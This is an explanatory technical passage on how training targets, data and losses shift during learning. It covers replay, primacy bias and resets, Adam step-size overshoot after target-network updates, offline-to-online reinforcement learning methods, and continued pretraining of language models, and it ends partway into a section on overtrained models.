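The targets would move even if the policy never changed. If an agent earns 1 at every step forever and the discount factor is 0.99, the true value of its state is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If the estimate starts at 0 and each round of training sets it equal to its target, it passes 50 after 69 rounds and 99 only after 459. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list this movement of the targets as one of three kinds of change that an agent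 faces in an unchanging environment. The others are that a new policy visits different states and that it changes the true values.

Many algorithms compute the targets with a target network, a frozen copy of the critic. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which learn the value of each action and usually pick the best one, replace this copy at regular intervals. Between replacements the formula for the targets is fixed, and at each replacement all the targets can jump at once. *Adam on Local Time* (Ellis, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats this kind of training as a sequence of separate supervised problems, much like the relabelled CIFAR-10 tasks. Other algorithms move the target network a little at every step, so the targets change more gradually.

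Agents like DQN also keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they can train on many times. Keeping old transitions makes the inputs change more slowly, but it also means the agent trains most often on its earliest experience. If an agent keeps everything and draws one stored transition at random at each of a million steps, it will draw the 1,000th transition about 6.9 times on average and the 500,000th only 0.7 times. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead collects a batch of experience with the current policy, trains on it briefly and discards it, so every batch starts a small new training phase.

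### Lasting damage from early experience

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested an extreme case of the harm early data can do. They used the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. In one version, the agent collected 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them, and then went back to normal training. It still had not recovered after collecting almost a million more data points.

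This could happen because an agent that moves badly collects poor data, or because a network that has overfitted cannot learn even from good data. To find out which, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that had failed because it made nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and gave its replay buffer to an agent with fresh random weights. The new agent improved quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the problem was the old weights and not the data. This is the same loss of plasticity seen in the CIFAR-10 networks, except that here the agent produced all of its changing data and targets itself.

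Their remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the layers to new random weights while keeping the replay buffer. The table gives average scores over the middle half of the runs. A score of 1 on the Atari games is the level of a human player, and the maximum score for the simulated robots is 1,000.

| Agent and tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
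| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robots with exact measurements | All | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robots with camera images | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap only for SAC. On a running task that SAC already solved every time, resets caused drops in performance, but the agent recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the replay buffer as well seriously hurt performance, which again suggests that the useful knowledge was in the data. Common remedies for overfitting, such as penalizing large weights, did not remove the bias.

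Putting a random output layer on top of trained features damaged the pretrained image classifiers. Resetting the last layer of SPR does the same thing, but probably with less harm. Feature distortion hurt the classifiers mainly on inputs that their training data did not cover, and SPR's buffer leaves fewer such inputs because it holds the agent's whole history.

Igl and colleagues found a less obvious kind of damage, in networks that still fit their training data well. Experiments on agents are hard to interpret because any change to the training also changes the data, so the researchers imitated the shifts with CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained an image network for 2,500 passes, altering the data only during the first 1,000. One version started with a small part of the dataset and gradually added the rest, like an agent that reaches new states. Another started with wrong labels and gradually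 corrected them, like a critic with a persistent bias. In a third, the wrong labels changed at every pass, like a critic whose errors fluctuate.

After 1,500 more passes on the full, correct dataset, test error was still 23.4 percent for the network that started with few photographs, 19.2 percent for the one that started with persistent wrong labels and 16.8 percent for the one that started with changing wrong labels, compared with 14.8 percent for the network whose data was never altered. Training error was between 0.17 and 0.20 percent for all four networks. Liu and Mou found that networks stayed able to fit new data when changes were gradual, and these networks did fit it. But gradual change evidently does not guarantee that a network will generalize as well as one that had the right data from the start.

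Igl and colleagues suggest that a network keeps using old features when they are good enough for the new data, even if better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks on altered data, then on the correct data, and measured how useful the features were at the switch by fitting a new output layer to them. Final accuracy dropped markedly when those features gave around 60 percent accuracy, but only slightly when they gave about 30 percent. Dead units can't be the main explanation, because they should also have hurt the networks with nearly useless features.

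The remedy proposed by Igl and colleagues, Iterated Relearning (ITER), periodically trains a fresh network to copy the agent's policy and value estimates, then replaces the old network with it. The weight on the copying loss falls steadily to zero while the ordinary reinforcement learning loss stays on. This is close to loss smoothing, except that it starts from random weights and so discards the old features on purpose. ITER improved PPO on new levels of six video games. In one, a climbing game, performance on the training levels did not improve, as one would expect if the benefit came from better features. But Igl and colleagues note that copying a network into a fresh one with the same architecture can improve test accuracy even when the data never changed, so the gains don't prove that shifting data had caused the problem.

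Research on plasticity in agents has since turned to other causes. Patil and colleagues cite *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn* (2025), which focuses on churn, the change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the current training batch. Churn also occurred in the two-weight model, where training on (1, 1) raised the prediction for (1, 0) from 1 to 1.5. In a bootstrapping agent, such a change can also move the targets of other states.

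### Steps that are too large after a jump

Some of the trouble comes from the optimizer instead of the network. Most agents train with Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2$$

Each step is the learning rate times m/√v. If the gradient g is steady, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so the step size equals the learning rate however large g is.

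This breaks down when a new target network makes the gradients much larger. The average m mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients, while v reflects about the last thousand, so m grows long before √v catches up. Ellis and colleagues derive the size of the steps for a gradient that has been constant for a long time and then becomes k times as large with the same sign. On the nth step after the jump, it is

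$$\frac{\text{step}}{\text{learning rate}} = \frac{0.9^n + k\,(1-0.9^n)}{\sqrt{0.999^n + k^2\,(1-0.999^n)}}$$

After a tenfold jump in the gradient, the step size peaks on the 17th step at 5.2 times the learning rate, with a numerator of 0.17 + 8.33 = 8.50 and a denominator of √(0.98 + 1.69) = 1.63. In the earlier example, the error for a single state grew a hundredfold when its target moved. A hundredfold jump in the gradient gives a peak of 6.6 times the learning rate after 12 steps, and larger jumps hardly raise the peak further.

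Adam has a similar problem at the start of training, when both averages are zero. It corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵗ, where t counts the steps since training began. Late in training t is large, so the correction has no effect when the targets jump. Ellis and colleagues propose Adam-Rel, which resets t to zero whenever the target network changes but keeps both averages. The table gives the size of each step relative to the learning rate.

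| Steps after the change | Adam, tenfold jump | Adam-Rel, tenfold jump | Adam-Rel, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| 17 | 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Adam-Rel prevents the oversized steps, but it also makes steps smaller when there has been no jump. Over the roughly thousand steps that DQN takes between target changes, this works much like learning-rate warm-up, which did as well as loss smoothing on the scrambled pixels. An improvement with Adam-Rel could therefore come from preventing oversized steps or from the warm-up effect.

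An alternative is to discard the averages as well. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, argue that averages from an earlier target can point the wrong way for the new one. They found that resetting the optimizer's whole state at each new target significantly improved Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on Atari games.

Ellis and colleagues got the opposite result for full resets. They trained DQN on ten Atari games chosen to predict the median result on a larger set, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Adam-Rel reached 65.7 percent of human performance, plain Adam 28.8 percent, and Adam with full resets 23.5 percent. Full resets also did worse than plain Adam on the games that Asadi and colleagues had used, although they scored roughly what Asadi and colleagues had reported for them. So the two groups seem to disagree mainly about how well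 plain Adam does, which depends heavily on tuning.

PPO starts a new problem with every batch and may make only 16 updates before the next one, so Adam has little time to rebuild its averages after a full reset. In Craftax, a survival game, full resets did much worse than plain Adam. Adam-Rel did better than plain Adam, especially on the hardest achievements, such as collecting diamonds.

Oversized steps may not have been the whole problem. In the same experiment, Ellis and colleagues also tried an earlier proposal to use the same decay rate for both averages. This rules out the overshoot in the formula, because an average can't be larger than the root of the average square if both use the same weights, but it did not significantly improve on ordinary Adam. Equal decay rates also change Adam in other ways, but the result suggests that some of Adam-Rel's benefit comes from its smaller steps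 in general.

### Smoothing old and new value targets

Patil and colleagues also applied loss smoothing to the critic. At chosen times, they store a batch of experience together with its targets. The old objective is the critic's error on these outdated targets, and the new objective is its error on the current ones. If both targets belonged to the same transition, mixing the two errors would be the same as training on a blended target, because the loss is a squared error. For the earlier targets of 50.5 and 60.4, a weight of 0.3 on the new one would give a blended target of 53.5.

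They tested smoothing with PPO and TD3. TD3 already has a replay buffer and a target network, but it recomputes the targets for the old transitions in its buffer, so the buffer does not preserve the old objective as the stored batch does. Smoothing improved TD3 on 5 of 6 simulated-robot tasks from Brax, and PPO on 15 of 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which Nikishin and colleagues had also used. Performance nearly doubled on some tasks. PPO made little progress on three humanoid tasks, with or without smoothing.

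If smoothing had no effect and each task were a coin toss, 15 or more wins out of 18 would happen only 0.4 percent of the time, and 5 or more out of 6 would happen 11 percent of the time. But smoothing had an advantage in this comparison. Because the targets drift all the time, the old phase has no natural end, so Patil and colleagues declared a new phase every n steps and tuned both n and the length of the ramp for each task. Plain TD3 and PPO had no such settings to tune. Picking the best of several noisy runs can make a useless method look helpful, so the number of wins is weaker evidence than it seems. Patil and colleagues call the results exploratory.

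The PPO agents used SimbaV2, a 2025 network design with strong built-in normalization, so the gains were over a modern network. Comparing smoothing with periodic resets would be more informative, because smoothing keeps old estimates for a while and resets discard old weights. Smoothing is meant to prevent damage at each change, whereas resets address damage that has built up over a long time, so an agent might benefit from both.

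### When the environment changes too

So far the environment has stayed the same and only the agent has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "distributional shift" only for changes that learning doesn't cause. In the notation of training phases, the data distribution D(θ) can change because the weights θ change or because the rule D itself changes. Patil and colleagues count both as shifts, while Wibowo and colleagues count only a change in D. By their definition, a change in the pattern of moving obstacles is a shift, but movement that follows a fixed pattern is not.

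They divide the rule into five parts, any of which can change: the starting states, the way the environment responds to actions (the dynamics), the reward, the way a state produces an observation, and the implementation of the policy. The implementation changes, for example, when an engineer rounds the network's numbers to save memory. In the three-way split, new starting states, observations and implementations mainly change the inputs, and a new reward changes the signals. New dynamics change both, because the agent ends up in different states and its actions have different values.

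To compare the five, they trained DQN, PPO and A2C to reach a target on a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles. Like PPO, A2C learns only from fresh experience. They changed one part of the rule after 250 of the 400 training episodes. The table gives the average success rate in percent over five runs, for the last 50 episodes before the change and for the 150 after it.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
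|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 96 | 81 | 73 |
| Observation: the agent's view shifts by one cell in each direction | 44 | 56 | 76 |
| Dynamics: obstacles start to move | 80 | 59 | 46 |
| Starting states: right side of the grid instead of the bottom | 55 | 72 | 59 |
| Implementation: rounded action scores | 87 | 82 | 81 |
| Reward: new amounts for moves, collisions and the target | 75 | 63 | 68 |

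The shifted view more than halved DQN's success rate but hardly affected PPO, while moving obstacles hurt PPO most and DQN much less. DQN had the highest success rate of the three under both new dynamics and new rewards, even though its replay buffer was full of transitions from the old rule. PPO was still improving before the change, so a higher score afterwards does not mean the change was harmless. Every agent did worse than the same algorithm without a change. The results varied widely between runs, and Wibowo and colleagues caution that several differences between algorithms are small by comparison. The experiment is better evidence that the kind of change matters than that any one algorithm is robust.

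Their measure of the immediate damage is almost uninformative here. It compares the success rate just before and just after the change, but each rate is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so one new episode can move it by at most 2 points. The largest drop they report is exactly 2 points, for DQN with new starting states. The averages in the table also understate the damage, because the first 49 values after the change still include episodes from before it.

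Policies that have stopped learning are also affected more by some changes than by others. In published results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed, a simulated running robot scored 5,751 points in normal conditions, 901 with random noise added to its observations, and 3,790 with noise of the same numerical spread added to its actions. However, the same spread may not be an equally serious disturbance in both places.

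An agent may not notice a change in its environment until it acts. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left side of a room 70 percent of the time. Later it starts there only 30 percent of the time, but someone has also mirrored its camera, so the right side now looks like the left. The agent still observes "left" in 70 percent of its starts, so no statistic of those first observations can reveal the change. The difference can show up once the agent moves, because the picture then shifts in the wrong direction.

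## From a fixed dataset to live interaction in reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded transitions (state, action, reward and next state) without acting, which is useful when practice would be slow or dangerous. When it later starts to act and keeps learning from the results, its inputs and learning signals change. This happens to any agent that learns from its own actions, but here the change is sudden. The loss often changes as well, because the caution that offline training needs can limit the agent's improvement once it can act.

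### Why offline training needs caution

An agent that overestimates an action's value normally corrects the error by trying the action and getting a lower reward than expected, but an offline agent cannot try it. Suppose ten actions missing from the dataset are all worth 50, and the critic's estimates for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The agent prefers the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is on average about 15 too high. Bootstrapping then carries this error into the value targets of earlier states.

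Offline algorithms guard against this mainly by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions or by lowering the value estimates of unrecorded ones.

In TD3, the critic estimates action values Q(s, a), and a second network, the actor, chooses the action π(s), such as a set of motor torques. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapted TD3 to fixed datasets by adding a single term to the actor's loss. The result, TD3+BC, became a standard baseline. Its actor loss, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes out in this form, is

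$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD3+BC}} = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\|\pi(s)-a\|^2\big]$$

where D is the dataset. The first term favours actions that the critic values highly. The second is behaviour cloning (the "BC" in the name), which penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action. As *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, TD3+BC also divides the values by their mean absolute size. That keeps the balance between the two terms from depending on the units of the reward. With the setting that Patil and colleagues used, λ is 2.5 divided by that mean.

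### What disappears at the switch

Online, the actor goes back to the ordinary TD3 loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD3}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

The copying term and the factor λ are both gone. To see what each one did, suppose that an action a is a single number between −1 and 1 and that the mean absolute value of the critic's estimates is 250, so λ = 0.01. In one state, the recorded action is 0, and the critic's estimate rises by 50 for each unit of a. Apart from a constant, the TD3+BC loss for this state is −0.5a + a², which is lowest at a = 0.25. At that point, the value term pushes the action up and the copying term pushes it down, each with a slope of 0.5.

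After the switch, the loss is −50a. It no longer has a copying term to keep the actor near the data, and the slope of the value term is a hundred times steeper than before. The actor moves toward 1, the limit of its range, even if the critic is wrong about actions so far from the data. Losing λ alone would have caused this, because with the copying term still in place the loss would be −50a + a², whose minimum at a = 25 is far outside the range. The jump in slope also makes Adam's steps too large for a while, as a new target network can.

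A plain blend of the two losses has the same problem, because even a small share of the TD3 loss outweighs the copying term. Patil and colleagues therefore change the size of the new loss gradually as well as its share:

$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD3+BC}} + \alpha\,c_\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TD3}}, \qquad c_\alpha = c_0^{\,1-\alpha}$$

Here c₀ is the factor that shrinks the TD3 loss to the size of the value term in TD3+BC, 0.01 in the example. The logarithm of c rises in a straight line as α goes from 0 to 1, so c is 0.01 at the start, 0.1 halfway and 1 at the end. The best action for the blended loss is

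$$a = 25\left(0.01 + \frac{\alpha\,c_\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

as long as that lies within the range. If c were 1 throughout, the best action would reach the limit when α was only 0.03, or about 1,500 steps into a ramp of 50,000. With the logarithmic schedule, this happens at α = 0.36, after about 18,000 steps. The agent has much longer to correct its critic with new experience before the copying term loses its hold.

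### When good actions look worse than bad ones

Agents can fail at the switch even if the loss stays the same. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the actor alone and adds a penalty to the critic's loss instead:

$$w\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The weight w sets its strength. The first average lowers the estimated values of actions the policy would take, and the second raises those of recorded actions. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found that this can leave the estimates far below the policy's actual returns. The gap does little harm until live interaction begins and the policy receives real returns.

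Suppose the pretrained policy's usual action is worth 80, but the critic estimates it at only 10. The agent tries a different action that is worth 30. The critic raises its estimate for that action towards 30, so the worse action now looks better and the actor moves towards it. Performance drops until the critic learns what the original action was worth. In a task where a robot had to pick up an object, Nakamoto and colleagues saw performance recover just as the value estimates rose to a realistic scale.

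Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL), changes one line of the penalty. It replaces Q(s, a) in the first average with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)$$

where V^μ(s) is the value of a reference policy. In practice it can be the return that the dataset records from that state onward. Once the estimate falls below this reference, the maximum no longer depends on Q, so the downward push stops. If the recorded return is 40, the estimate for the usual action stays at about 40, and an action worth 30 no longer looks better. An action worth 50 still would, so the calibration protects only against actions worse than the reference.

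Across eleven tasks, the average score rose from 42 to 71 during fine-tuning with CQL and from 44 to 90 with Cal-QL. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL helped most when the dataset covered a narrow range of behaviour. With a more varied dataset, CQL's values were already on a realistic scale, and the two methods did equally well.

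The same experiments also tested changing the loss while keeping the old data. Agents were first trained with CQL, then trained without its conservative penalty on a mixture of old and new transitions. Their average score fell from 42 to 29, although they improved from about 65 to 98 on two medium-sized mazes. Keeping the old data was therefore not always enough to make an abrupt change of loss safe.

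*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes OPT, a method that keeps the old critic and adds a second one. Before fine-tuning begins, OPT trains the new critic to adapt quickly to online data. The actor then learns from both critics. In the version Patil and colleagues tested, the frozen pretrained policy first collects 25,000 steps of experience, and the new critic alone receives 50,000 updates. On maze tasks, the weight on the new critic then rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 100,000 steps, so OPT also makes a gradual transition, in this case between two estimates of value.

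### The comparison on D4RL

Patil and colleagues compared these methods on 14 tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets for offline reinforcement learning. Six tasks are MuJoCo simulations of running robots, four are AntMaze tasks in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, and four are Adroit tasks for a robot hand. Each pretrained agent made one million offline updates and then took 500,000 steps online. They used five random seeds per task. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

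| Method | MuJoCo | AntMaze | Adroit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy, no fine-tuning | 34.5 | 35.0 | 12.6 | 27.3 |
| Online training from scratch | 53.2 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 39.4 |
| Hard switch | 70.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 | 58.2 |
| Cal-QL | 42.0 | 43.5 | 60.9 | 48.8 |
| OPT | 51.7 | 69.3 | 76.8 | 65.9 |
| Loss smoothing | 73.7 | 83.3 | 75.9 | 77.6 |

The overall score is the mean of the three group averages. Smoothing and the hard switch differ by 19.4 points, of which 12.3 come from AntMaze, 5.9 from Adroit and only 1.2 from MuJoCo.

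This matters because MuJoCo is the only group in which the loss changed from TD3+BC to TD3. The standard errors of its averages are about 10 points, partly because the tasks differ so much, and the single-task results are no more convincing. On a hopping robot with randomly collected data, smoothing scored 77.9 and the hard switch 55.0, but with standard errors of 17 and 10 points. On the other five tasks, the hard switch averaged 73.3 and smoothing 72.9. So there is little sign that abruptly changing the loss did lasting harm here. These robots get a reward at every step, which probably lets the critic correct its mistakes quickly. The table would not show a temporary collapse, because its scores come from the last three evaluations.

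For AntMaze and Adroit, the agents used SPOT both offline and online, so the form of the loss stayed the same. SPOT penalizes actions to which a model of the dataset assigns low probability. It normally relaxes this penalty during fine-tuning, but the hard switch kept it at full strength. The hard switch also kept the old transitions in its replay buffer, so it wasn't naive fine-tuning in the strict sense. Smoothing faded out the old data and finished on new data alone, so its large lead on AntMaze could come from the gradual transition, from eventually removing the old data, or from both.

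One Adroit task, opening a door, accounts for nearly all of that group's gap. The pretrained policy scored 0.3, and the hard switch still scored 0.3 after 500,000 steps. Training from scratch reached 58.3, smoothing 63.4 and OPT 72.1. The pretrained agent had no skill to forget, but its old weights, data and penalty kept it from learning. On AntMaze, by contrast, training from scratch scored 0 on all four mazes, so whatever the agents achieved there depended on pretraining.

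The mazes also needed a longer ramp. Patil and colleagues tried four lengths and chose 50,000 steps for MuJoCo and Adroit but 250,000 for AntMaze. The maze robot gets its reward only at the goal, so if it loses the ability to get there, it has almost nothing to relearn from. The offline objective therefore has to stay until the robot can reach the goal reliably without it. On one medium-sized maze, the pretrained robot succeeded in 38 percent of attempts. If fine-tuning reduced this to 0.1 percent and each attempt took 1,000 steps, the robot would get 500 attempts in the whole online phase and have a 39 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

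The ranking of the other methods deserves some caution. Patil and colleagues chose the ramp lengths from results on these same tasks, which favours smoothing. They also reimplemented the competing methods with small two-layer networks. Their Cal-QL scored 0 and 28 on the two medium-sized mazes, where Nakamoto and colleagues had reported 97 and 98, so its low overall score probably reflects the new set-up more than the method. OPT did slightly better than smoothing on Adroit, but its scores of 15 and 9 on two of the randomly collected MuJoCo datasets lowered its average.

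### Whether the old data has to stay

Loss smoothing needs the offline dataset for the first part of fine-tuning, and many other methods use it throughout. Keeping the dataset can be expensive, and privacy rules or licences may forbid it. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that an agent can do without the dataset after a short warm-up.

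Two standard algorithms, including CQL, dropped to almost no successes on a simulated kitchen task when fine-tuning continued without the old data, and they never recovered. The critic still fitted the new experience well, but its errors on the old data grew. The less of that data remained in the training mix, the more these errors grew.

Zhou and colleagues call the mechanism a downward spiral. Suppose the critic correctly estimates a state's value as 59. The policy moves to a next state with a value of 60, but there it would take an action missing from the dataset, and conservative training has pushed the estimate for that action down to 10. With no immediate reward and a discount of 0.99, the target for the first state is 9.9. Training lowers the correct estimate to match this target, and the low value then spreads to earlier states. The policy may lose its useful behaviour before the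 estimates recover.

Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL) lets the frozen pretrained policy act for 5,000 steps before any weights change. This warm-up collects data and is unrelated to learning-rate warm-up. The agent then switches to an ordinary online algorithm without old data or a conservative penalty, making four updates per step and using ten critics with layer normalization. In three environments, leaving out the warm-up made performance worse or much more variable. Filling the buffer with old transitions worked less well than filling it with the same number of fresh ones, presumably because the agent needs correct values for the states it visits now.

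WSRL did as well as or better than methods that kept the old data. On a real robot arm that had to insert a block with pegs into a frame, it raised successes from 13 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A competing method that started from random weights but used the recorded data had no successes after 50 minutes.

WSRL still works after abruptly changing both the data and the loss, which seems inconsistent with the fall in average score from 42 to 29 when agents dropped the CQL penalty. But most WSRL runs started from Cal-QL's values, which are better scaled, and the ten critics probably helped too.

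In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why the old data helps in some experiments and not in others. They compare the average return in the dataset with that of the pretrained policy, and propose that fine-tuning should preserve whichever has the higher return, the dataset or the policy. They tested this in 63 combinations of dataset, task and pretraining algorithm, with ten seeds each. Methods relying on the policy used either a warm-up or the old offline penalty. Methods relying on the dataset drew half of each batch from it, with or without resetting the weights.

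| Before fine-tuning | Relying on the policy won | No clear difference | Relying on the dataset won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy better (32 settings) | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| About equal (8 settings) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Dataset better (23 settings) | 1 | 3 | 19 |

A policy can be worse than its own dataset when the recordings come from near-experts but success is too rare for offline training to reproduce. In 13 of the 23 settings where the policy was worse, resetting the weights and keeping the data beat keeping both. This is consistent with the door task, where the old weights were a handicap. Where the policy was better than its dataset, the warm-up beat the offline penalty in 27 of 32 settings.

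Li and colleagues also measured the critic's error on the old data after a warm-up. In a typical case with a weak policy, the critic's loss rose above 1,000 and its value estimates diverged. With a strong policy, the loss peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. The rule is easy to apply, but average return is a crude measure, because a dataset of mostly poor attempts can still contain the one route that the agent needs. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the choice of fine-tuning method as case-specific, since no single method is best in every environment.

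Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical of the warm-up. In *ANCHOR*, they report that changing its length did not reliably prevent an early collapse in six tasks of the same kinds that Zhou and colleagues used. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WSRL loses performance at first, but regard this as acceptable if the agent recovers quickly. Cho and colleagues measure the largest drop in the first 100,000 steps separately from the final result, because the drop itself can do harm on a real robot or in healthcare.

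They also question whether the critic is the main problem. When they penalized changes in the critic's outputs, the critic changed more slowly, but performance still collapsed. ANCHOR therefore holds the actor near the pretrained policy with a KL penalty, whose weight β falls steadily to zero. It also keeps a small part of CQL's penalty on the critic. If nothing else limited the policy, the best one at each moment would be

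$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{off}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

where π_off is the pretrained policy. Suppose the pretrained policy takes one action 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and the critic now puts the second action's value 1 point higher. At β = 1, its probability rises to 23 percent. At β = 0.25, it rises to 86 percent, and as β approaches zero it approaches 100. The critic's influence therefore grows only as it has had more time to learn from online experience. The ramp is much like the one in loss smoothing, but it requires only a copy of the old policy and none of the old data. ANCHOR greatly reduced the early drop and had the best average final success rate in its inventors' own tests. It helped most when the pretrained policy was worth preserving.

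Keeping the old loss without the old data can be worse than dropping both. In TD3+BC, the copying term pulls the actor towards recorded actions. Once the agent's own experience has replaced the recordings, the same term makes the agent copy itself, including its early mistakes. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) found that this quickly erases what the agent learned in pretraining. The agents in the study used a flow model, which turns random noise into actions and can represent several good choices for one state. Freezing this model and continuing to train only the parts that judge or select its actions made the agents learn much better across 35 tasks.

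On a task with two cubes, agents did better the sooner they stopped copying, which is evidence against a gradual transition. Agents that stopped immediately reached a success rate of 85 percent, those that stopped after 200,000 steps reached 71 percent, and those that never stopped reached 40 percent. A warm-up of 25,000 steps kept agents that continued copying from collapsing completely, but stopping still worked much better. These results don't contradict loss smoothing, which always computes the old loss on old data.

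Freezing a model of past behaviour works only if the model is expressive enough. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extended TD3+BC into ReBRAC, whose policy centres on a single action in each state. Islam and colleagues also tested ReBRAC, and its performance collapsed without the old data, whether or not it kept the copying term. So the hard switch's good results on MuJoCo don't carry over to every task.

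Results on physical robots are also mixed. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) used a warm-up in place of simulator data. The warm-up made learning more stable for a four-legged robot and a small race car, but a robot arm learned well without one. Newer methods can still lose performance at first. In 24 runs of the method in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents took a median of 12,000 online steps to return to their earlier level, and the slowest took 38,000. For practical use, the paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

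## From pretraining to instruction tuning in language models

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning of a language model on requests and good responses to them. It keeps the next-token loss used in pretraining, whereas an agent that moves from recordings to live practice may need a new loss function.

The inputs and the signals still change. Pretraining text includes recipes, court rulings and program code, while instruction data consist mostly of conversations. The same input can also have a different continuation. On the web, "What is the capital of France?" may appear in a list of quiz questions, followed by another question. In instruction data, it is followed by an answer. If the pretrained model gives an answer a probability of only 10 percent, instruction tuning has to raise this towards 100 percent and lower the probability of continuations that were correct during pretraining.

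### Continued pretraining

The change is milder when a developer continues pretraining on a new collection of broad text. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) tested whether this could replace retraining from scratch on the old and new text together. They took a model of 405 million weights, pretrained on an English collection called the Pile, and trained it further on hundreds of billions of tokens from either SlimPajama, another English collection, or German text.

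Without replay, the loss on the Pile rose far more after training on German than after training on SlimPajama. Replay prevented most of this increase, but the larger shift needed more of it. Ibrahim and colleagues used 5 percent old text for SlimPajama and 25 percent for German. They kept the total computation fixed, so each old token replaced a new one. With a suitable learning rate, the models performed about as well on average as models retrained on everything, and took much less computation to train. The result for the two English collections also held for a model with 10 billion weights.

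The learning rate needs attention because pretraining usually ends with a very small one. After a short warm-up, many developers lower it along a cosine curve:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big)$$

Here t counts the steps after warm-up and T is the length of the schedule. If η_min is a tenth of η_max, the last steps are a tenth as large as the first. Small steps let the weights settle, but they are too slow for learning a large new dataset. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate at the start of the new phase, which they call re-warming, and then lowered it again. Both changes were necessary for learning the new data well. But large steps also disturb what the model learned earlier, so a lower peak learning rate reduces forgetting but also reduces new learning.

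To avoid re-warming, they suggested holding the learning rate constant for most of training and lowering it only when someone needs a finished model. To add data later, the developer resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the decay. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, DeepSeek did something similar in 2024 when it trained a pre-decay checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 on 6 trillion more tokens with 30 percent replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

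More recent evidence also favours starting fine-tuning before the learning rate decays. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million weights on general web text and then on a small specialized dataset. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, in which the specialized data had its own learning-rate schedule, with a single schedule that covered both stages and decayed in the last 10 percent of training. To match the single schedule, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 2.8 times as much specialized data for instruction following, 6.4 times as much for mathematics and 9.9 times as much for code. Kotha and Liang think this is probably because the single schedule avoids re-warming and keeps the optimizer's running averages. Many public models come only in fully decayed form, and they ask developers to publish checkpoints from before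 the decay, together with those averages.

### When more pretraining makes a worse model

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases where better pretrained models were unexpectedly worse after instruction tuning. They named this catastrophic overtraining.

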